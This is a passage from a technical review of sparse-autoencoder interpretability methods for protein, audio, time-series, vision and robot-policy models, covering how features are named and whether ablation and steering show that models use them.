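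Shuffling can help show whether a structure comes from the data. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features active a few words earlier help to reconstruct a language model's current activation, and that this benefit disappears after training on shuffled activations. A comparable test for the clinical SAE would randomly assign the variables to clinical systems before training. If coherence were still near 92%, the penalty would be producing it.

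## Naming features when people cannot read the input

In text, a language model can name an SAE feature by comparing passages that activate the feature with passages that don't. Peng and colleagues also describe checking the name by having a language model mark which new passages contain the proposed concept, then measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's activations.

Both steps need a reader who understands the input. When people cannot read it, researchers use a substitute, such as a database of annotations, a captioning program or artificial data with known properties. A feature can then get only the names that the substitute supplies.

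### Matching protein features to a database

Swiss-Prot is a collection of expert-reviewed protein records. Many records mark the residues that form a binding site, a short motif or a domain (a distinct structural or functional part of a protein). *InterPLM* uses these marks to name the features of its ESM-2 SAEs.

1. The researchers took 50,000 proteins and turned the marks into 433 yes-or-no concepts. They used half of the proteins to find matches and the other half to test them.
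2. They rescaled each feature so that its highest strength was 1, and counted it as active wherever it exceeded a threshold. They tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8.
3. For each pair of feature and concept, the precision P is the share of active residues that have the annotation. The recall R is the share of annotated domains in which the feature correctly picks out at least one residue.
4. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R) at the best threshold. A feature matches a concept if F1 is above 0.5 on both halves of the data.

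The F1 score here combines precision over residues with recall over whole domains, so a feature can score well without being active throughout each one. For example, one feature for tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA, has a precision of 1 and is active at two positions in each of the 45 recombinase domains in the test set. Because the domains are long, it covers only 1.1% of their residues. With ordinary recall, its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.011/1.011, or about 0.02. Counting domains raises both recall and F1 to 1.

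A feature that was active at random residues would also touch most long domains, but its precision would only equal b, the share of all residues that have the annotation. Its F1 would be about 2b/(1 + b), which exceeds 0.5 only if the annotation covers more than a third of all residues. Lenient recall alone is therefore unlikely to give a feature a high F1 for a rare concept. It does make the names imprecise, since "tyrosine recombinase domain" describes a long region and doesn't explain what is special about the two positions.

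| | Units per layer | Matching units, at most | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 (25%) | 143 |
| Neurons | 320 | 46 (14%) | 15 |

The number of matching features is 55 times the number of matching neurons, but the SAE's dictionary is also 32 times as large as the layer. Counting distinct concepts is a fairer comparison, and the SAE matches almost ten times as many as the neurons do. An SAE trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none. Some of the SAE's lead may come from selection, because the researchers trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one whose features best matched the annotations, a choice they didn't have with neurons. This selection also favours SAEs that represent concepts biologists have already annotated.

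### A feature that exposed a missing annotation

One of the features is active at a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. The F1 score counts the exception as an error, but that protein does contain the motif, and Swiss-Prot is missing the annotation. The residues around the active one closely resemble the annotated motifs, and InterPro, which combines several protein databases, lists a Nudix motif in the same protein.

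Gaps like this lower the measured precision of good features, so some features below the 0.5 cutoff may deserve a name. But a researcher who expects gaps can excuse any false positive as a missing annotation. InterPro settled the Nudix case only because others had already found the motif. *InterPLM* also proposes new binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, based on where a feature is active, but says these need further validation.

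Motif databases grow slowly because biologists have to find protein regions that share a function and then align them to establish each motif. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports only about 350 motifs in a standard database as of 2025. Concepts from the Swiss-Prot database account for less than 20% of *InterPLM*'s features across layers.

### Descriptions for every feature

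*InterPLM* used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to name more of the remaining features. For each feature, Claude received the database records of about 40 proteins, along with how strongly each protein activated the feature and at which residues. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

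This is a proper test on new proteins, but a description can pass it without being very specific. The test proteins ranged from strong activation to none, so a description that only identified the right protein family could score well. Claude also relied on what biologists had written in the records. Its predictions were less accurate for one feature that responds to a helix-like structure, which appears in proteins with quite different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

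In 2026, the SAE for the larger protein model ESMC came with descriptions of all 16,384 features, written by a group of GPT-5 agents. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, the largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). Some descriptions may be inaccurate, because a language model that has to describe every feature will write something plausible even about features that have no single meaning.

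The enzyme study finds that the descriptions make biochemical sense. For example, the feature that best distinguishes hydrolases (enzymes that break bonds using water) has a description of the catalytic site typical of many hydrolases. But an agent that knew which proteins activated this feature could have written the same description from textbook knowledge, even if the feature responded to something else in those proteins.

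The feature is also a weak sign of a hydrolase. Its mutual information with the class is 0.025, and hydrolases make up 1,100 of the 4,868 enzymes in the study. By my calculation, the feature removes only 3% to 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, depending on which unit of information the study used. The study's classifier picks the right one of 161 enzyme classes 78.9% of the time, but that doesn't test the descriptions either. The classifier uses only the activations, so shuffling the descriptions wouldn't change its accuracy.

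### Naming protein features by shape

*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, from August 2026, looks for patterns that written annotations miss. It uses 44 numbers to describe the stretch of 21 residues around each position. Most measure how the protein's backbone bends, twists and packs together, and a few describe its amino acids. For each ESM-2 feature, the researchers train a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

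| Source of the label | Features with a significant association, layer 4 |
|---|---|
| Local shape | 92.8% |
| Position in the sequence | 79.2% |
| Sequence motif | 77.6% |
| InterPro annotation of the residue | 61.5% |

An association counts as significant if the predictions fit the real active residues better than they fit shuffled ones. This test is easy to pass, as the second row shows: 79% of the features pass it for "tends to be active near one end", which few people would accept as a feature's meaning.

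The paper therefore also measures how well shape predicts each feature, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.01. At layer 4, 82% of the features with a significant association scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6. Roughly 17% of all features in the dictionary scored 0.3 or higher, compared with the 92.8% that had a significant association.

The method is most convincing where it separates features that share a database label. For example, four features match InterPro's "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but they are active on different parts of one protein. The first is active on the middle third of a helix-rich region, the second on the two outer thirds, the third on the segments that connect this region to the next, and the fourth on the next region. Someone relying on InterPro would probably have called these features duplicates.

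Shape can also help with proteins that nobody has annotated. The researchers applied their classifiers to proteins known only from environmental DNA, and at layer 6 about 4% of features had a median score above 0.5. But AlphaFold predicted the structures, and its predictions are less reliable for such unfamiliar proteins. A person still has to turn the classifier's 44 inputs into words. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which studies nanobodies (small antibody fragments), similarly says that finding the meaning of individual features still relies heavily on manual expert analysis.

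### "A man is speaking"

People can name an audio feature by listening to the sounds that activate it, but they can't do this for thousands of features. Aparin and colleagues automated the naming for Whisper and HuBERT. They extracted the frames where a feature was active, joined them into two-second clips and ran a captioning model on each clip. GPT-4o mini then merged the captions into one label.

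This produced labels such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", which weren't in the recordings' annotations. But a feature for the syllable "ba" got the label "a man is speaking", because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds and described speech only in general terms. The two-second clips were also hard to caption because each contains 100 frames, which may come from many different words and speakers. Aparin and colleagues note that the captioning model can interpret a clip full of one vowel as several people talking.

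The label is true of every clip but leaves out what the feature distinguishes, so someone who searched the labels for syllables would conclude that the SAE had found none.

Aparin and colleagues had a better substitute for speech sounds. They aligned recordings with their transcripts and labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the feature's active frames. At least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT. This test is lenient because only one active feature has to be correct. If 20 labelled features were active at a frame and their labels were chosen at random from 40 equally common phonemes, at least one would be correct 40% of the time.

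A label can also be too broad. Aparin and colleagues found single features for laughter and whispering but no reliable one for "animal sounds", and they suggest that the models spread this concept over many features. The captions suggest a simpler possibility, that individual features may detect particular animals. A "birds chirping" feature would miss dogs and cats, so it would score badly as a detector of animal sounds even if it detected birds perfectly.

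Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid captions because they consider current audio models too unreliable to describe features. They measure the pitch, loudness and timbre of each moment of sound and train linear probes to predict these from the SAE's features. The probes' weights show how much each feature contributes to, say, the note C4. They test three models that compress audio, including EnCodec, which Aparin and colleagues dropped as not sparse enough.

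| Property | Number of classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75% to 87% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 56% to 63% |
| Loudness, the other two models | 20 | 17% to 49% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17% to 46% |

Formulas don't confuse one sound with another as a captioning model does, but they cover only properties that someone can measure. Paek and colleagues reduce timbre to one number, the sound's energy-weighted average frequency. Pitch, loudness and this number together would not identify the syllable "ba", and the low scores for timbre may reflect the choice of this number as much as the models.

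### What an unlabelled Chronos feature means

Researchers can also name features using artificial time series, which Pandey and colleagues used to test probes. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained SAEs at six points in a large version of the forecasting model Chronos, then computed the correlation between each feature's activations on artificial series and known properties of those series, such as trends, level shifts and noise. Each feature was named after the property with the highest correlation, or marked "unknown" if no correlation was high enough. Only 8,462 of the 49,152 features (17.2%) were named after a property.

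| Point in the model | Labelled | Active at all |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, block 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Encoder, block 11 | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Encoder, block 23 | 59.8% | 54.0% |
| Decoder, block 11 | 3.1% | Not given |
| Decoder, block 11, cross-attention | 4.2% | Not given |
| Decoder, block 23 | 5.5% | Not given |

Most of the unlabelled encoder features are probably dead, so the other 82.8% are unlikely to all be concepts that nobody has identified yet. In all three encoder layers, the share of labelled features is close to the share that were active at all, though slightly higher, presumably because the two figures come from different data. If most of the unlabelled features are dead, the rise from 4.9% to 59.8% mainly shows that more features survived training in the later layers, not that those layers contain more recognisable concepts.

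Labeling features by correlation can also miss an active feature that responds only to the middle of a quantity's range. Suppose the frequencies in the artificial series are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a feature is active only between 0.45 and 0.55. The feature responds only to frequency, but its correlation with frequency is zero because it is inactive at both ends of the range. SAEs often divide a continuous quantity among features that each cover a narrow range, and this method can label only the features near the ends.

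The labels that features did get may also be unreliable. In block 11 of the encoder, 1,024 features are labelled "level shift up" and fewer than ten "level shift down", though a forecasting model should need both. Many of the "level shift up" features may simply respond to high values, which an upward shift also produces. Mishra describes the labels as heuristic, and the share of features with a label rose from 15.3% to 17.2% when he refined the labelling code. The layer with the most labels is not the one where removing a feature harms forecasts most.

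### Steering on a blank picture

People can name an image feature by looking at pictures, and a language model that accepts images can do the same for thousands of features. The usual method shows the model the pictures that activate a feature most. But those pictures also share content that the feature doesn't respond to, which makes it harder to name correctly. If a feature responds to branches, many of its top pictures may show birds.

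Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, described features without using the pictures that activate them. They used models in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one feature's direction at every position in a middle layer, and asked the language model to describe the image. For one feature, the pictures that activated it most led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of intertwined branches with small berries.

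The names were compared using pictures that an image generator drew from each one. A name's score is the probability that one of its pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so chance level is 0.5.

| Basis for the name | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five pictures, with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five pictures, with heatmaps and steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

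Steering alone gives worse names on average, but better ones for features that respond to backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which steering and top pictures with heatmaps differed most in how well the name matched the active patches. In InternVL3, the heatmap method named an animal in 125 cases where steering had named a background. When the researchers hid the inactive patches instead of adding a heatmap, this happened only 19 times. Most of these errors therefore came from showing the language model the inactive patches, and hiding them is a simpler fix than steering.

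Names from steering also improved when the researchers used a larger language model with the same vision encoder, so some poor names were due to the language model. With better names, researchers can find concepts that a model was thought to lack. Earlier work had identified features for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their new descriptions and found what look like both kinds of feature in Gemma 3's encoder, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

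The method needs a language model that has already learned to interpret the encoder's activations. ESM-2 and Chronos have none attached.

### Borrowing names from a text SAE

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li et al., 2026) describes VISTA, a method that avoids naming visual features. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that other researchers had already trained on a language model's text activations and labelled. A small linear layer, the projector, converts a vision encoder's output into inputs for that language model. Training normally adjusts the projector so that the language model gives good answers about pictures. VISTA adds a penalty for the SAE's error in reconstructing the language model's activations at image positions, which pushes those activations towards combinations of features that already have names.

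To test the labels, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features at each layer and had another language model check whether at least one label described something in the picture. With DINOv2 and a small Gemma 2 model, the penalty roughly tripled the success rate on average. The labels also predict what edits do. The researchers tried to replace an object in each of 100 pictures by adding another object's text direction at the original object's patches. They succeeded without side effects in 59 pictures, compared with 3 when they trained the projector without the penalty.

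The choice of vision encoder affects whether a feature's name describes the patch that activates it. With DINOv2, 93% of the most active patches lay inside the box around the named object, but with CLIP only 20% did, so a CLIP patch's label can describe something elsewhere in the picture.

VISTA changes the activations before naming them, so its labels describe the retrained system and may not fit DINOv2's own concepts. It can't accurately name a visual concept that has no counterpart in the text SAE. Kravets and colleagues expect rare concepts to activate broader text features instead. A texture that people have no word for might then be labeled "fabric", and a reader couldn't tell from the labels that this had happened.

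### Games with a known state

Games come closest to a perfect source of labels because a program can compute the exact state of a chess or Othello board at every move. The labels contain no errors or gaps, and researchers can generate as many as they need. *InterPLM* cites these labels as a way to evaluate features without subjective judgement.

Researchers who compute labels from the input still have to choose which labels to compute. In Othello, labels for black and white discs were accurate, but the model actually represented discs as "mine" and "theirs". Taufeeque and colleagues knew everything about the Sokoban board and still couldn't identify 21 of the agent's 96 channels.

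### Are SAEs best for unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs mainly for discovering unknown concepts. In their example, researchers want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts, and the researchers select those that predict clicks.

They also explain why an unreliable feature does little harm here. Once the researchers have taken an idea such as "surprise" from a feature, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether it predicts clicks. This check doesn't use the SAE, so it will catch a false lead.

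This check needs a correct name and an independent way to apply it, and unknown concepts are the least likely to have either. Testing "a man is speaking" against the recordings would show that the name was wrong, but wouldn't give the correct name, "ba". The Nudix motif was easy to confirm because it was already in InterPro, but researchers can't look up a motif that is in no database.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher doesn't know beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar, as surprise is. This limited meaning makes their argument easier to defend than it may sound. SAEs can be useful for this kind of discovery wherever good labels exist. The claim that SAEs can find concepts no one has described is much stronger, and the protein studies offer candidates for such concepts more than confirmed cases.

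Even when no one can say what a feature means, an experiment can sometimes test whether the parts of the input it highlights matter. The nanobody study found features that are more active in heat-resistant nanobodies, and some of them point to residues that nobody had previously linked to stability. A laboratory could replace those residues and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

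## Whether the model uses the feature

A feature can be accurately named and still have no effect on the model's output. A probe could read the Sokoban agent's next box, for example, but editing that representation changed almost nothing. Ablation and steering both test whether a feature affects the output, but their results can differ. Ablating a feature the model normally relies on may change little if the model has a backup, and steering may change the output only because it sets the feature to a strength that never occurs naturally.

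### A fair ablation

When an SAE rebuilds an activation without one feature, the result also lacks everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any difference from the untouched model therefore reflects both losses and can't be attributed to the feature alone.

Suppose a forecasting model normally has an error of 1.0. Replacing the activation with its full reconstruction raises the error to 3.0, and leaving one feature out of the reconstruction raises it to 3.1. Removing the feature therefore adds 0.1 to the error of the full reconstruction. If we compared with the untouched model instead, removing the feature would appear to add 2.1, because that difference includes the 2.0 added by the reconstruction itself. Even a dead feature would then appear to add 2.0, although removing it changes nothing.

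TSEVAL, the evaluation protocol that Liu and Xie published alongside TSAE, uses the full reconstruction as its baseline:

sensitivity of feature i = average of [ℓ(f(ĥ₋ᵢ), y) − ℓ(f(ĥ), y)].

Here ĥ is the full reconstruction, ĥ₋ᵢ is the reconstruction without feature i, f is the rest of the forecasting model, y is the observed outcome, and ℓ is the forecast error. A positive score means forecasts get worse without the feature. Both terms include the reconstruction error, so most of its effect cancels. Some may remain, because removing a feature can have an unusual effect when a poor reconstruction has already distorted the model's activations. The paper's separate control avoids this by editing the original activation directly.

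A fair ablation also needs a *matched perturbation* as a control, because removing almost any part of an activation can hurt the model's performance, whatever that part represents. The control should change the activation about as often and by about as much as the ablation does, but in an unrelated direction.

Liu and Xie partly do this for a few TSAE features in the forecaster PatchTST. They paired features that closely follow a property of the signal, such as its slope, with control features that follow it less closely but are active about equally often, within a factor of 1.4. Removing the shared features moved the forecast 2.04 to 2.40 times as much as removing their controls. For features private to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two.

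These ratios would be more convincing if each control also matched its selected feature in strength. If controls are typically half as strong as the selected features, the ratio could be near 2 even if PatchTST were equally sensitive to both directions.

The same correction works for steering. *Beyond Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on steering vision models, amplifies the active features, decodes them, and subtracts the SAE's ordinary reconstruction to get the steering direction. Whatever the SAE failed to rebuild is missing from both reconstructions, so it doesn't affect the direction.

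### All 392 ablations in Chronos

Mishra removed single features from three encoder layers of Chronos. He reports that all 392 ablations made the forecasts worse and concludes that all the tested features are causally relevant. He measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a range of forecast outcomes with the actual one (lower is better). He also removed the features cumulatively, from one up to all of them.

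| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise, one removed | Largest rise, one removed | Error from start to end of joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Removing any one of the 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but removing all 200 together barely changed it. Redundant features would produce the opposite pattern, where removing one does little harm and removing all of them does a lot.

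A fixed increase in error from the SAE's reconstruction would explain both results. If the single ablations compare a rebuilt activation with the untouched model, and reconstruction alone adds about 2.37 to the error, then every ablation will seem to raise the error by about 2.37, even if the feature does nothing. The joint removal starts from a rebuilt activation, so its error already includes this increase and stays near 3.59 throughout. The untouched model's error would then be about 1.2, and the SAE would roughly triple it.

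The paper calls its baseline only the "original" score, so this is an inference, but the starting errors of the joint removals support it. If those runs started from the untouched model, all three layers should start at about the same error, but they start at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62. The high start at block 5 makes sense only if the first feature removed there was one whose removal raises the error a lot.

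Ablating inactive features would settle the question with little extra work, because a rise of 2.37 could then come only from the reconstruction. Nearly half of the dictionary at block 23 is inactive.

Removing 64 features at block 11, the middle layer, raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32. Both figures include the effect of the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction can't explain the increase. Chronos's forecasts therefore seem to depend on something that these features carry together. However, the experiment lacks a control perturbation of matched size. This matters because the SAE has only 64 active features at each position, so removing 64 of the features with the largest contributions may delete much of the activation.

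The results for single features at this layer are less reliable. Removing one feature reportedly raised the error by 38.61, more than removing 64 features together did. Perhaps the other features push the forecast off course when this one is missing, so that removing them all does less harm, but noise is at least as likely an explanation. The runs with 64 features used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. In such a run at block 23, removing one feature raised the error by 11.65, but in the larger run, with four times the data and twice the samples, removing any single feature raised it by at most 2.44. If Mishra ranked the features the same way in both runs, the feature with the 11.65 result was among the 200 tested in the larger run.

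The larger run also casts doubt on the improvement at block 23, where removing features had reduced the error from 3.62 to 2.73. With more data, the error fell by only 0.01. Mishra suggests that the original improvement occurred because the removed features help on other kinds of data but increase the error on this kind. His conclusion that Chronos relies mainly on detecting abrupt changes depends on the block 11 results and on labels that are also doubtful.

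### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain only noise. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE features and picked the 100 features with the largest weights. They then lowered the features that predicted an error and raised those that predicted no error, with α setting the strength of the change. The false detection rates below are averages over three collections of non-speech sounds.

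| Setting | False speech detections | Word errors on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper without an SAE | Not given | 5.1% |
| SAE, no steering | 0.37 | 5.2% |
| Ordinary steering vector | 0.22 | 5.3% |
| 100 SAE features, α = 1 | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| 100 SAE features, α = 3 | 0.01 | 98.4% |

Comparing 0.37 with 0.11 is fair because both runs include the SAE's reconstruction error. At triple strength (last row), Whisper almost never detects speech in noise, but it can no longer transcribe speech either. The word error rate therefore has to be reported too, since a program that always answered "no speech" would do equally well on the first measure.

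Several of the same researchers tested this more widely in a June 2026 follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues). They scaled each change to the feature's average strength and needed only 10 to 25 features.

| Model | Features steered | Hallucination rate | English word errors | Chinese character errors |
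|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small | 25, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Small | 25, first layer | 0.9% | 124.0% | 750.8% |
| Large | None | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large | 10, last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |
| Large | 10 at each of two layers | 27.3% | 3.7% | 59.9% |

(Error rates can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.)

The starting rates are much higher than in the earlier study, mainly because the definition of a false detection changed. The earlier study counted a clip as a false detection if Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below 0.5. The later study counted it if that probability was below 0.6 or if Whisper's confidence in its transcript was high enough. The two sets of rates therefore can't be compared directly.

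The later study also uses unmodified Whisper as its baseline, so its figures include the effect of inserting the SAE. This hardly matters for the small model, where inserting the SAE without steering left the average hallucination rate at 72.6%. For the large model, inserting the SAE without steering lowered the rate from 86.9% to 78.7% on average across layers. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from the SAE's reconstruction rather than from steering.

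The damage to Chinese, which a test on English alone would have missed, has a similar explanation, at least in part. The SAE's training data contained no Chinese speech, and its reconstruction alone raised the small model's character error rate from 22% to 30% on average. Steering at the last layer then raised it to 79%.

Steering the SAE features worked better than adding the average difference between activations for clips with and without hallucinations. At the last layer of the large model, that simpler method lowered the rate only to 82.4%. The selected SAE features are therefore useful controls, but this result doesn't show that they normally cause Whisper's false detections. SAE steering adds a fixed amount to features even when they are inactive. Multiplying the features changes only those already active, and Aparin and colleagues found that this reduced hallucinations less in the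 small model when they steered only a few features. Steering may therefore work partly by activating features that Whisper wasn't using on those clips.

### One in nine features in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many features can steer CLIP towards a specific word. They set one feature to a strength of 150 at every patch and recorded the change in the probability CLIP assigned to each of 5,000 words. The steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is close to 1 if steering moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if steering spreads the probability evenly over n words. Their cutoff of 0.10 therefore corresponds to roughly ten words.

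At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) passed, and the share in the deeper layers was typically 10% to 15%. About 100 of the layer 11 features that passed moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

CLIP may still use the other features. A feature may have an effect only in combination with others, or may represent something that none of the 5,000 words describes. A strength of 150 may also push the activation far outside its normal range, or off a curved manifold, where CLIP's response is no longer informative.

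Passing the test is also weaker evidence of use than it seems, because layer 11 is CLIP's last and little computation remains between the edit and the comparison with words. Steering there mainly shows which words a direction points towards. The score doesn't measure whether these words match the pictures that normally activate the feature, or even whether they are related to one another.

About the same share of neurons as SAE features is steerable, but the SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. In a 25% sample of each, steering features reached about 550 words and steering neurons reached about 50. The sample contained roughly 64 times as many features as neurons, so each neuron reached more words on average than each feature, but the SAE offers a wider choice of controls.

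Ablation gives better evidence that CLIP uses some of its features. CLIP can misclassify a picture when the name of another object is written on it. Joseph and colleagues found 495 features linked to such writing, about 1% of the SAE's dictionary, and set them to zero. Accuracy on three test sets of these pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The baseline was CLIP without the SAE, so the SAE's reconstruction could account for part of the change, but it is unlikely to account for a gain of 25 points.

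Their results on hair colour are less convincing. CLIP's classification of celebrities as male or female depends partly on whether the person is blond. Removing features for blondness raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the accuracies reported for this group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 pictures, which would make the gain only six pictures. The 81.1% also comes from the best SAE at the best layers.

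### Antibodies and enzymes

Antibody models are a clear example of how a feature can track a concept without controlling it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studied p-IgGen, a small model that writes antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. Each antibody chain is built from several gene segments, and the researchers looked for features that indicate which version of one segment, the J gene, the heavy chain uses.

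A linear classifier that used TopK features to identify the J gene had an average F1 score of 0.93, and individual features were active on the stretch of the chain that the J gene encodes. But adding such a feature's direction to p-IgGen's activations during generation didn't reliably make the model produce the corresponding gene. The researchers found the same general pattern in two other antibody models.

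The order in which p-IgGen generates residues could explain this. A feature active on the J segment may detect a segment the model has already begun to generate, after the J gene has largely been determined. A feature that influences which gene is used would have to act earlier, perhaps at residues that don't yet show anything about the J gene. Searching for features whose activity matches the finished segment would tend to miss it.

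The standard for a match was also fairly loose for rare genes. A feature's F1 score had to beat the score of always answering "yes" by 0.2. For a gene that 5% of antibodies use, always answering "yes" scores about 0.10, so an F1 of 0.30 was enough.

Haque and colleagues had more success with *Ordered SAEs*. These are trained so that the first feature alone reconstructs the activation as well as it can, then the first two together, and so on through the dictionary, so early features have to represent broad structure that affects many activations. These early features could steer generation reliably, but their activity was harder to interpret. The ordering may not be the only reason for the difference, since the Ordered SAEs also had dictionaries a quarter of the size and were trained on about 100,000 antibodies instead of 1.8 million.

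In this case, the features that were easiest to name didn't control the model's output. Steering with TopK features failed, but this doesn't show that p-IgGen lacks a representation of the J gene that affects its output, because steering with directions from another SAE worked.

Steering has succeeded in other protein models. In their review *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design*, Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz (2025) report that researchers used SAE features linked to enzyme activity to make the model ZymCTRL generate more active α-amylases, enzymes that break down starch. The review doesn't give the size of the improvement or compare it with a matched perturbation. It also notes that no steering method can readily produce properties the model hasn't learned to represent.

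### Robot arms that move the wrong way

Robot policies are well suited to interventions because the effect of an edit can be seen in how the robot moves. OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces the robot's next movement.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, October 2026) shows how well prediction alone can work, using SAE features from OpenVLA to predict whether an attempt at a household task would fail. Given one failed and one successful attempt, predictions from the features gave the failed one the higher risk 81% of the time, compared with 80% for predictions from the raw activations. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, typically with the gripper hovering near an object without moving it.

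This feature may not affect OpenVLA's actions. Its activations come from the model's first layer and are averaged over the image, so it could just be detecting that the image shows a stalled robot. Some features may predict failure only because they detect a difficult task. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that detected this task would predict failure well. This explanation is less likely for the hovering feature, because the failures linked to it came from four tasks. Rogers and colleagues present their features as possible causes of failure, but don't intervene on them to test this.

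In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) added that test in November. They named features for movements such as "up" and checked the names on new attempts. They then *clamped* one feature at a time, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot moved. As controls, they clamped other features to the same multiple and added random directions of equal size.

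In OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100% for 12 of 14 movements. The controls never raised it by more than 8 percentage points. The other two movements were both "down" and improved less. The table compares some of these results with those for π0.5, a policy that computes its movements in a separate part of the network.

| Policy | Feature clamped | Movement measured | No clamp | Clamped | Other features clamped |
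|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | "Up" | Up | 14% | 100% | 13% |
| OpenVLA | "Down" | Down | 35% | 54% | 20% |
| π0.5 | "+x" | +x | 36% | 6% | 48% |
| π0.5 | "−x" | +x | 36% | 100% | 22% |

In π0.5, the feature that is active when the arm is about to move in the +x direction makes it move the other way. Raising a feature associated with −x produces movement towards +x. (The "−x" feature predicts its movement too poorly to pass the researchers' naming rule.)

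Ahmed and colleagues computed the direction in activation space that most increases movement towards a given side. All nine named features they tested pointed somewhat against this direction. Four linear probes trained on labelled movements did too, which suggests that the names themselves are not at fault. The cosines ranged from −0.08 to −0.26. These are small, but two random directions in the layer's 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in size.

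The researchers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. One possible mechanism is feedback. The policy produces a movement by repeatedly refining a draft, and each refinement takes the current draft as part of its input. If a feature represents how much +x movement the draft already contains, it will predict the final movement well, but later layers might respond to a high value by correcting the draft in the opposite direction. Testing this would require following the feature's effect from one refinement to the next.

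The clamp was stronger than any activation π0.5 or OpenVLA normally produces, so it shows that these directions can move the arm, but not how much they contribute to an ordinary movement. For some of the π0.5 features that push towards +x, the effect grew in proportion to the size of the edit, which suggests that smaller, more natural changes also affect the movement.

The reversal doesn't affect a monitor that only reads the features. Ahmed and colleagues built such a monitor, and it detected π0.5's failures about as well as one that used the full activations. But an engineer who raised the "+x" feature to correct an arm drifting towards −x would make the drift worse.

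## Whether a second training run finds the same features

A feature that reliably moves a robot arm may be missing from the dictionary if someone trains the SAE again. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same activations can produce quite different dictionaries. Three separate claims are at stake:

- The same model gives the same features when a researcher retrains the SAE.
- Different models of one modality, such as HuBERT and Whisper, share features.
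- Different modalities share features, so that one feature responds both to pictures of a bus and to the word "bus".

Evidence on the first claim limits what we can learn about the other two. If two SAEs trained on HuBERT agree on half their features, we can't expect an SAE trained on Whisper to agree with either on more than half.

### Matching by direction and by activity

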